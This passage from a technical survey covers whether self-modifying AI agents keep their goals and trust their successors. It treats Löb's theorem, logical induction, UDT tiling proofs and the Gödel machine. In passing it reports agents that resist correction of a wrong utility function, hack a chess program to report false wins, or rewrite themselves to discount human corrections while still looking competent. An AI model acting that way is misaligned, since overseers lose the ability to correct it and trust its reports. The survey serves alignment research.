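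However, it isn't clear what *k* would mean to an intelligent agent, or why such an agent would care about keeping a town dry for an unspecified number of days. The method also has trouble with sensors, because a successor will read rain gauges whose readings its parent can't know in advance. The parent could check that the successor would be safe with every possible combination of readings, but thirty yes-or-no sensors have more than a billion combinations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could avoid checking every combination by letting the parent reason in ZF about what is true in the successor's environment. But then the grandparent needed a stronger theory than ZF, and the great-grandparent a stronger one still. They thought a symbol like *k* would probably also remove the need for ever stronger theories, but they hadn't written out a proof.

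Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took the idea closer to software in 2015 with a version for HOL, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. They had to assume infinite sets larger than any that standard set theory can prove to exist. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), a reviewer of their paper noted that the proof system apparently had no working checker inside HOL yet, and found it hard to predict how far the method could go in practice. MIRI agreed in a reply that Open Philanthropy published, and said Kumar's follow-up project was slow going because of rough edges in HOL.

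### Probabilities about probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that accepts high probability instead of proof might escape it. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz studied a function P that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P itself. They wanted P to obey the laws of probability and to satisfy a reflection principle: if P(*A*) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(*A*) lies between *a* and *b*". For example, if P gives a 70% chance of rain upstream, it must give probability 1 to the sentence that this figure is between 69.9% and 70.1%, and the same holds for any narrower interval around 70%, but P need not give probability 1 to the figure being exactly 70%.

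Self-referring sentences make that small gap necessary. Let *G* be the sentence "P gives *G* a probability below 1". If P(*G*) were 0.9, P would give probability 1 to the claim that P(*G*) is between 0.8 and 0.95. That claim implies *G*, so P(*G*) would have to be 1, not 0.9. The same contradiction follows for any other number below 1, so P(*G*) must be 1. *G* is therefore false, even though P gives it probability 1. For every number below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99, P also gives probability 1 to the claim that P(*G*) is above that number. Its error about P(*G*) is therefore smaller than any positive number.

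Christiano and colleagues proved that a function with these properties exists. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem and provides no way of calculating P. No program can calculate it, because that would require settling too many undecidable questions. As of 2013, nobody had designed an agent that would use such a function.

P also lacks one kind of self-trust that an agent would want, even though it has an accurate picture of its own beliefs. Let *H* be the sentence "P gives *H* a probability below 0.8". The reflection principle forces P(*H*) to be exactly 0.8. On the condition that P gives *H* a probability of at least 0.8, a reasoner that trusts its own judgement should also give *H* a probability of at least 0.8. But the conditional probability is 0, because *H* is false under that condition.

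### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the single perfect function with a program that improves its probabilities every day. The paper describes the program as a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price each day is the program's probability for the sentence that day. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. By day *n*, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most *n* characters.

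A trader is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell based on the day and the prices so far. It *exploits* the market if, over all days and all valuations of its shares compatible with the theorems published by that day, its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, where "efficient" means that the time needed to compute the strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some power of *n*. A program that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

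Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process outputs the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on it makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price.

Sentences like *H* could make fair prices impossible. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 80 cents. A trader could buy it below 80 cents and sell it otherwise, and so would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither at some price in between. Given a series of such sentences, one for each day, the market's prices converge to 80 cents.

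The same idea can be used to build a logical inductor. The construction combines the efficient traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and searches daily for prices at which the supertrader has almost nothing to gain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a short form of the main theorem: for any deductive process, some computable sequence of beliefs satisfies the criterion.

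A logical inductor can assign high probability to conclusions long before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compared it to G. H. Hardy, who checked Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. If a quick method keeps producing true theorems, the inductor's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if the proof appears much later. Otherwise a trader could make money by buying the method's claims. An agent could come to trust a more capable successor in the same way, as long as the successor's claims are provable and somebody eventually checks enough of them.

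The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's own future. Roughly, it states:

(probability today of *A*, on the condition that the later probability of *A* will be above *p*) is at least about *p*.

If the dam computer learned that it would later assign a probability of more than 90% to "opening the gate is safe", it would now assign that sentence a probability of about 90% or more, even without knowing what would persuade it. This is close to what Vingean reflection requires. The exact theorem avoids the trouble with *H* by applying the condition gradually, with zero weight at *p* and full weight slightly above it. Sentences like *H* end up so close to *p* that they get almost no weight.

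But the theorem holds only in the limit. It applies to a series of sentences, one for each day, and "about" means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero over time, so it gives no guarantee for any particular day. Someone could overwrite an inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, and the inductor would still meet the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a finite time. The inductor would eventually correct its prices, but it might already have opened the gate by then.

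Garrabrant and colleagues could give only poor bounds on how fast their program converges, so its errors may not shrink quickly enough to keep the total risk small over many rewrites.

A logical inductor isn't a decision procedure either, because it has no rule for turning its probabilities into actions. If the dam computer has to decide by noon whether to open the gate, it should spend the morning on that question, but an inductor assigns probabilities to more and more sentences regardless of which ones matter to anybody. Garrabrant and colleagues called the inductor "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

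### What the repairs have in common

The table compares the four repairs with the requirements that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set.

| Repair | Endless chain of similar successors | Trust in another machine's reasoning | Trust in one's own future reasoning | Going from "provable in each case" to "true in all cases" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending theories | Yes | Only if the machine uses a later theory in the sequence | No | No |
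| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | If *k* > 0, with *k* reduced by one | If *k* > 0, with *k* reduced by one | Only if *k* > 0 |
| Probabilistic reflection | No agent designed | Not shown | Accurate self-knowledge, but trust can fail | No |
| Logical induction | No agent designed | In the limit, if its claims are provable | In the limit | No |

None of the repairs fully meets the last requirement, and Weaver proved that no consistent system of the usual kind can. Two of them would give an agent false beliefs. The descending theories prove for each number that it doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, but they also prove that some number does. Probabilistic reflection has the same fault. P assigns probability 1 to P(*G*) being above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, but also to P(*G*) being less than 1, which would put it below some number in that sequence.

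A logical inductor remains undecided about whether Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, and the probability it assigns to consistency does not converge to 1. But for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day *n* that PA has no proof of a contradiction using at most *f*(*n*) symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out that some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because no computable method can both be logically consistent in the limit and become certain of every general claim whose instances are all true.

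Parametric polymorphism comes closest to meeting all four requirements, and the only thing its agents can't prove is that *k* is greater than 0. It still assumes an agent that acts only on proofs. Logical induction suits an uncertain agent better, but it doesn't guarantee anything by a particular date.

### Changing the logic, or giving up certainty

Some researchers have looked for reasoning that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to. Weaver added to PA a notion of what a machine may *assert*, and let the machine act on a proof that a statement is assertible. He showed that such a system, if its arithmetic is sound, can in effect verify its own soundness. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the machine can't in general infer *A* from "*A* is assertible".

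*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem from proof systems to the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. Many of these logics assume the same three facts that the proof of Löb's theorem uses, with "the agent knows" in place of "*T* proves". They also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that the agent never believes a contradiction. Once the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs, these assumptions contradict each other. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction, and defends them as models of human-like knowledge and belief. They may describe a thoughtful person well, but they are less help to a machine that searches for proofs in PA, because the three facts are theorems about that kind of search and so can't be dropped.

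*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a "heuristic estimator", a program that would take a quantity and some arguments about it and return a best guess, which later arguments could change. Suppose one argument shows that a further argument exists, and that the further one would show the quantity to be large. An estimator that trusts itself should raise its guess before seeing the further argument. According to the paper, Löb's theorem and similar obstacles don't seem to rule this out. The estimator's guesses are never final, so mistaken trust needn't lead to a contradiction, and a later argument can correct it. This is only a plausible hope about a program nobody had built, and being able to revise a guess is less useful once an agent has acted on it, for example by opening a dam's gate.

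## Whether an expected-utility maximiser would keep its goal and its decision theory

An agent that weighs probabilities instead of searching for proofs may have a simpler reason to keep its goal. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost every advanced AI would protect its utility function from change because it would judge any change by the goals it already has, the same reason Yudkowsky gave in 2001. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who suggests that it burn them. The agent refuses because a future spent burning books is terrible by its present standards.

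Omohundro also explained why he expected advanced AIs to be maximisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel without ending up better off. An agent that examines its own design has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and an agent with no inconsistencies behaves as if it maximises expected utility. A particular machine may still not become a perfect maximiser, because an agent gains nothing by removing an inconsistency that wastes fewer resources than the repair would use.

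He knew of a few agents that would change their utility functions. One has an odd goal about its own code, such as maximising the time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. Another is short of memory and deletes parts of the function that it never expects to use. Carl Shulman had pointed out a more important exception. An agent may benefit from giving itself a desire for revenge on anyone who harms it, however much it loses by taking revenge, and then letting its rivals read the new function in its code. If they believe it, they leave the agent alone, and it may never have to take revenge.

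### Three ways to value a rewrite

Whether an agent refuses to change its goal also depends on how its designers wrote the expected-utility calculation. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies a model in which an agent, at every step, acts on the world and chooses the policy it will use at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any series of actions and observations, and the agent can always keep its current one. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9, its total discounted utility is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

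To value a rewrite, the agent needs a utility function to score the future and a prediction of how it will act there. Everitt and colleagues defined three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will continue to choose its actions even after a rewrite.
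- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

The realistic agent values an action at the expectation of *u* + γ*V*, where *u* is the current utility function's score for this step and *V* is the value, by that same function, of the new policy taking over. The ignorant agent calculates *V* for the old policy instead. The hedonistic agent also assumes the old policy, but replaces *u* with the new utility function's score.

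Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose that the agent expects an average utility of 0.6 per game while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops caring, and that γ is 0.9. Counting from the first game after the rewrite, the agents value their options like this:

| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to the constant 1 | Decision |
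|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved that switching to a constant utility function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. The agent might then act only to survive and keep receiving its constant reward, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself, but it might damage its own circuits by accident because it does not distinguish harmful rewrites from harmless ones.

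Their main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then in every situation the agent actually reaches, its current policy chooses an action exactly as good, by the *original* utility function, as the one the first policy would have chosen. The proof starts with an optimal agent considering a successor that would act worse than the first policy after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this successor has a lower expected utility than the first policy. An optimal agent therefore doesn't choose it, and the successor it does choose is optimal too. The same argument then applies to that successor.

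The theorem allows harmless rewrites, such as a faster version of the same code. It also allows a later policy to behave badly in situations the agent will never reach. It assumes that the agent always finds the best action, that it correctly predicts how rewriting itself will affect its behaviour, and that utilities and observations depend on what the agent does in the world, not on its code.

Even under these assumptions, a realistic agent may not do what its designers want. The chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might hack the chess program to report wins that never happened. And if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it.

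### Agents that are slightly less than perfect

No real machine finds the best action every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but let the agent fall slightly short. At the start, their agent's expected utility is within some small amount ε of the best possible. They proved that by step *t* the policy it is then running may be worse than its first policy by, on average, as much as

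min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The second quantity, 1/(1−γ), is the most utility that any agent can get, so the loss can eventually be total.

The proof uses discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1)δ at step 1. The agent can fall short by at most ε at step 1, so γ^(*t*−1)δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(*t*−1).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum of 10. The possible loss grows to about 10% of the maximum by step 23 and to all of it by step 45. Making the agent a thousand times more accurate delays the point at which it could lose everything by only about 66 steps.

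Tětek and colleagues also showed that an agent can come close to this worst case. With these numbers, it could act perfectly for 44 steps, replacing itself at each step with the next policy on a list, and then do the worst possible thing forever. At the start, the loss from step 45 onwards counts for about 0.097, which is less than 0.1, so the agent meets the standard.

In Yudkowsky's argument about a billion rewrites, every rewrite carries a new risk, whereas here the agent may make just one small error of judgement, at the beginning, about a future it hardly cares about. If its designers discount the future in the same way, they lose almost nothing. But designers often add a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable, and they would still consider a disaster at step 45 unacceptable. A fixed decision rule that came within ε of the best in *every* situation would still do so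 at step 45, but a self-modifying agent can replace that rule with one that doesn't.

The bound also limits only the average loss, so it can allow a rare disaster. With the same numbers, an agent could switch to a policy that works perfectly unless the agent sees a particular 1-in-100 observation at the first step, after which the policy fails completely. This lowers expected utility by at most 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

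Tětek and colleagues found that three other kinds of error don't grow over time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor can still choose perfectly by its own standards. If it does, the theorem about realistic agents applies, so the agent keeps those slightly wrong standards.

But an error that doesn't grow may still be large. When γ is 0.9, a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step lowers the agent's total utility by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Beliefs that are wrong by up to one percentage point about each next observation can lower it by about 1.65. The wrong discount factor can be much worse. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives the next six or seven steps as much weight as all later steps together. If the correct factor is 0.99, it may give up about 87 out of a possible 100 for early gains.

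These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues didn't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so quickly. Their agent can make any rewrite at any time, and nobody can correct it. They didn't model an agent whose errors are random and mostly tiny, which might do much better. Their result rules out a general guarantee that a nearly perfect maximiser will stay nearly perfect.

### Newcomb's problem

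Even a perfect maximiser may have a reason to change itself if others can read or predict its code, as Shulman's vengeful agent shows. Such an agent might keep its goal but replace its decision theory, its rule for working out what each action is worth. The theorem about realistic agents excludes such cases because it assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its code.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already studied the agent, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Whichever choice the agent makes, the predictor has a 99% chance of having predicted it. The average winnings are:

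- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the agent's choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, so it uses these figures and recommends taking only that box. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the choice causes. The predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent cannot change that now. In either case, taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both.

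Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday and expects to face the boxes on Friday. If the predictor will scan its code on Wednesday, the rewrite causes the predictor to see different code. Becoming an agent that takes one box is therefore worth $990,000, against $11,000 for staying the same, so the agent rewrites itself. If the predictor scanned the code on Sunday, a rewrite on Monday can't affect what is in the box, so becoming a one-boxer would only lose the agent $1,000.

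By CDT's standards, the best successor takes one box if the scan happened after Monday's rewrite and both boxes if it happened before. It does far worse against the predictor that scanned before the rewrite, even if the two predictors are equally accurate. The successor keeps the agent's goal of making money but no longer follows CDT, so any proof that depended on how a CDT agent reasons would not cover it.

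### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), written up in 2010, was meant to remove this instability. An agent's decision is the result of a calculation, and a predictor that models the agent accurately has to reproduce that result. A TDT agent therefore chooses as if it were setting the result everywhere the calculation is run, including in the predictor's model. It takes one box whether the scan happened on Sunday or Wednesday, so in Newcomb's problem it has no reason to rewrite itself.

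The main objection is that the agent must work out what would happen if its calculation had a different result, although a fixed calculation can have only one. This is like asking what else would be different if 7 × 8 were 54, and there is no generally accepted way to answer such questions. The answer seems clear enough when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but much less clear when the predictor only knows the agent's habits, or when a rival runs a similar but not identical program.

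TDT is also unstable in some cases. Vladimir Nesov described one in 2009, called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying just loses the agent $10. An agent that updates its beliefs when it sees the coin, as TDT does, refuses to pay, so before the flip it would prefer to turn itself into an agent that pays.

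Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), also from 2009, has the agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. It pays the $10 because committing to pay was worth $45 on average. It shouldn't need to rewrite itself to keep such commitments, since it already acts as if it had made them.

Critics object that a UDT agent gives away money for the sake of a world it knows doesn't exist. UDT's defenders can answer that the agent does better on average, but that average is calculated from the agent's initial beliefs, and if those were foolish, later evidence may not help. Suppose the agent was initially fairly sure that a being existed and would reward it for being disposed to pay tribute in worlds where the being didn't exist. The agent would keep paying even after finding overwhelming evidence that the being didn't exist.

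Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. For an observation *o*, it picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility given that the agent responds to *o* with *a*, always using the agent's original beliefs. Choosing actions separately can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if it chose red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chose red the first time, red is worth $4 and green $2, so it presses red. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies and picks "always green".

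### Updateless agents that approve of themselves

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport asked whether UDT agents tile, meaning that they have no motive to change their defining properties. They started from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. That observation removed an obstacle, but it didn't establish that any particular probabilistic agent would approve of its successors. Demski and colleagues tried to show this for UDT agents, and presented their proofs as sketches.

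UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is *fair*, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves a rewrite, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. For example, a robot could solder its circuits so that it will always press green, or it could pretend to solder them and press green anyway. In a fair world, the two policies are equally good. This result assumes that rewrites always work, that each one only fixes the agent's response to certain situations, and that a chain of rewrites always settles on one definite behaviour.

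This theorem reveals little about trust, because UDT 1.1 chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation and leaves its later self nothing to decide. UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it leaves later decisions until they arise. Demski and colleagues first proved that UDT 1.0 doesn't prefer to modify itself if the world is fair and the agent has no coordination problems. Having no coordination problems means that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The agent with the two buttons breaks this condition, because "always green" is the better policy but pressing green looks worse. Demski and colleagues found this theorem unsatisfying, because the agent trusts itself only because they assumed that it thinks its decisions are good.

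Their last theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. It replaces the earlier conditions on fairness and coordination with these five:

- *Limited self-modification*: each rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and that response can't be another rewrite.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: making a rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and later choosing the same response anyway.
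- *Faith in joint argmax*: "argmax" means the option with the highest value. Some pair of present and later actions is the best pair. The agent may not know which later action belongs to it, but on the condition that it will take that action, it must expect at least the value of the best pair.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair, when the present action in the pair isn't a rewrite.
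- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know what it will choose.

The dam computer illustrates the proof. On Monday it considers a rewrite that would force it to open the gate by one metre on Tuesday. Fine-grained fairness implies that this is worth the same as leaving its code alone and opening the gate by one metre on Tuesday anyway. That can't be better than the best pair of actions for the two days. Faith in joint argmax means the computer expects at least as much from Tuesday's half of the best pair, even without knowing what it is. Action coordination implies that this half is the action that will look best on its own on Tuesday. UDT 1.0 chooses whichever action looks best on its own, so the computer knows it will choose that one. The rewrite is therefore no better than leaving the code alone and deciding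 on Tuesday.

This comes much closer to Vingean reflection, because Monday's computer can trust Tuesday's without predicting its action. But faith in joint argmax is a very strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compared it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A good player may expect to find a decent move, but she usually can't put an exact value on it before she finds it. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own expectations, which self-referring sentences make difficult.

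A more realistic theorem would cover agents such as logical inductors, which haven't had time to work out all the consequences of their beliefs. But an inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, and UDT would rely on them for every decision.

Demski and colleagues want the agent to use new information unless there is a good reason to ignore it. They illustrated this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them and pay only if the chance of heads seems below 10/11. If Omega considers what the agent would do after every series of practice flips it might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. Demski and colleagues suggested further conditions that might make a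 logical inductor behave this way, but they had no proof that the conditions would work.

### Learning how good the next choice will be

A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption that the agent can foresee its own best choice. It allows the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε. This error enters the proof once and later steps don't enlarge it, so no rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. Mistakes about which action is best add further terms to the error.

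The errors are meant to shrink as the agent learns. It faces the same kind of decision many times and considers hypotheses that each specify a pair of actions and the reward to expect from them. It tracks which hypotheses lead to the reward they specify. Under the paper's conditions, the average error tends to zero.

A guarantee that an agent's average error tends to zero is much weaker than a guarantee that its errors stop. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Its average error tends to zero, but by the billionth step it has made more than 31,000 serious mistakes. If one of them is a rewrite that permanently corrupts its goal, the agent won't go on learning how to serve the original goal. Demski and colleagues had already warned that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never finishes seeing the consequences.

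The weaker theorem also needs an assumption about how the agent's choices are related. Suppose it must choose A or B now and X or Y later, with these rewards:

| | Later X | Later Y |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B whatever the agent does later. But if the agent believes that it will choose Y after A and X after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B. To exclude such cases, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* assumes that the agent's beliefs about its later choice don't depend on its present one. This assumption is awkward because the same program makes both choices and they will often be related.

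The paper gives two ways to drop this assumption. The first requires the agent's actual choice to be at least as good as every alternative for each possible later choice, but no longer guarantees that the agent finds the best overall policy. The second requires the agent to explore. Exploration is fine for a chess program, but if the dam computer has to try every gate setting in all weathers, it will eventually open the gate completely during a flood.

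### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

An agent may also keep a goal that it should revise. Everitt and colleagues noted that if a realistic agent's utility function is only its current guess about what people want, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It judges the future by its current guess, so it expects a future self with a different guess to pursue the wrong things. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility.

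Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, worry about a broader version of this problem. They build on a 2025 paper by Wang and others about the "utility–learning tension", in which rewrites that improve an agent's performance destroy the conditions it needs to learn.

The 2025 result concerns the *capacity* of a family of models, which is roughly how many different patterns the family can fit. Suppose doctors give a medical AI 100 corrections about which patients should not receive a drug. If the AI can choose from only a few simple rules, a rule that fits all 100 corrections will probably work for the next patient too. If it can fit any pattern in 100 cases, it can store the corrections as 100 separate exceptions without learning anything that applies to the next patient.

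A self-modifying agent can keep increasing its capacity. The 2025 paper found that learning guarantees which hold for every possible source of data remain valid only if one fixed limit applies to the capacity of every model the agent could become, not just its present one.

An agent may still be able to learn after losing the guarantee. Large neural networks often handle new cases well even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. The result is therefore better evidence that nobody can *prove* a self-expanding agent will remain correctable than that it will stop responding to correction.

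Wang and colleagues also suggest that an agent might have an incentive to become harder to correct. If it learns from both success at its task and human corrections, and the corrections tend to lower its score, it may gain by giving them less weight each time it rewrites itself. Ordinary tests might not detect this, because the agent would still do well at its task. In a small simulation, Wang and colleagues found that a system's visible performance could stay almost the same while corrections had less and less effect on it, but their claim that advanced agents would have a motive to bring this about is still a hypothesis.

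They propose testing whether a batch of corrections still changes the agent's general behaviour after a rewrite, and reserving part of the model for future corrections so that ordinary improvement can't use it up. A fixed limit on capacity would restore the mathematical guarantee more directly, but it would also limit how far the AI could improve itself.

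## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that always finds the best action. A Gödel machine can start with a much worse program, because it replaces that program only after proving that a particular replacement is better. Schmidhuber first described the machine in September 2003 and finished the fifth version of his report in December 2006. He named it after the self-referring sentences in Gödel's incompleteness proof because the machine writes proofs about itself.

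Earlier designs for a universal problem solver, such as those of the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, also searched for proofs, but their proof searchers were fixed. Schmidhuber thought that this typically slowed them down permanently by a constant factor of far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher. Schmidhuber (2009), in a journal version of the report, described the aim as leaving all the work, including the proof search, to the system itself.

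### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine runs in numbered steps and stops at step *T*. It receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and sends outputs that can affect its surroundings. Its initial software, *p*, contains two programs that run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for a program, *switchprog*, that would rewrite *p*, and for a proof that running *switchprog* would be useful.

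The proofs start from axioms that the designers write into the searcher. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, they describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the costs and rewards, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11";
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions;
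- the initial software itself;
- the goal, in the form of a utility function.

The software therefore contains a complete description of itself. This is possible because, as Schmidhuber pointed out, a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The searcher can extend a proof only with a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. A more unusual instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem, labelled with the time. It does not read any part that would change during the reading. None of these instructions can add an invalid line, so checking a finished proof is trivial.

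The usual utility function is the reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life. If *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment and *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, then

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*].

The switch is a single bit, *switchbit*, which starts at 0. The machine may set it to 1 only after proving a *target theorem*:

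*u*(*s*, *Env* at step *t*₁, with *switchbit* = 1) > *u*(*s*, *Env* at step *t*₁, with *switchbit* = 0).

In words, running *switchprog* at step *t*₁ has higher expected utility than leaving the software unchanged and continuing to search. Step *t*₁ has to be slightly in the future because checking the result and switching take time. If *t*₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets the bit, waits until it has, and hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite all of *p*, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber also allowed replacing > with ≥, which lets the machine make any change that it can prove won't lower expected utility.

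### One cycle of the machine

Suppose a machine lives for 1,000 steps and earns a point whenever it presses a lever, which it can do at most once per step. Its initial solver presses the lever on every tenth step. Its axioms describe all this. They also imply that installing any new program takes five steps, during which the machine can't press the lever, and that finding another proof would take at least 20 steps.

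The searcher tries a *switchprog* that would erase all the software and then press the lever at every step. For *t*₁ = 300, it proves the following:

1. If the machine switches, it spends steps 301 to 305 on the installation and then presses the lever 695 times.
2. If it doesn't switch, it can't finish another proof before step 320 or have a new program running before step 326. Until then it presses the lever only twice, at steps 310 and 320.
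3. From step 326 onwards, even the best imaginable program can press only once per step, or 675 times.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 677 points, which is less than 695.

Line 4 gives the target theorem, so the machine switches. The switch removes its proof searcher, so it will never improve again, but nothing is left to improve. Schmidhuber gave a similar example with a lever, and noted that in some "uninteresting environments" a machine gets the most reward by "becoming dumb".

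The proof compares 695 with 677, rather than with the 70 points that the old solver would earn in the remaining steps. The old software also includes a searcher, so leaving it unchanged now still allows any rewrite that the searcher might find later.

This can make a modest improvement harder to prove than a drastic one. For example, a patch might keep the searcher but make the solver press on every fifth step. This earns one extra point every ten steps, but installing the patch delays the search by five steps. If the search is going to find the program that presses at every step, the delay loses five points, so the patch is worth installing only if the search needs more than 50 steps to find that program. The searcher therefore has to prove that it won't find the program sooner, and the obvious way to find out is to run the search.

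### What the global optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the designers can formalize the utility function. It states that any rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The short proof relies on the fact that not switching means continuing to search, so the value of not switching already includes whatever the search would later find. The machine therefore won't accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one it would have found later.

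"Globally" here means only in comparison with what this searcher would find within the machine's lifetime. A far better program might exist whose proof is too long for the searcher to find.

People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents a later rewrite from being destructive. He answered that the first proof already covers all later rewrites. Utility includes every reward until step *T*, so a rewrite at step 300 has a lower value if it would lead to a disastrous one at step 900. If the machine can find such a proof, it doesn't face a separate, unexamined risk at each later rewrite, which was Yudkowsky's worry about a billion changes. But the proof concerns *expected* utility, so the machine may still accept a gamble. If waiting offers nothing better, a rewrite with a 99% chance of doubling all future reward and a 1% chance of wrecking the machine will pass.

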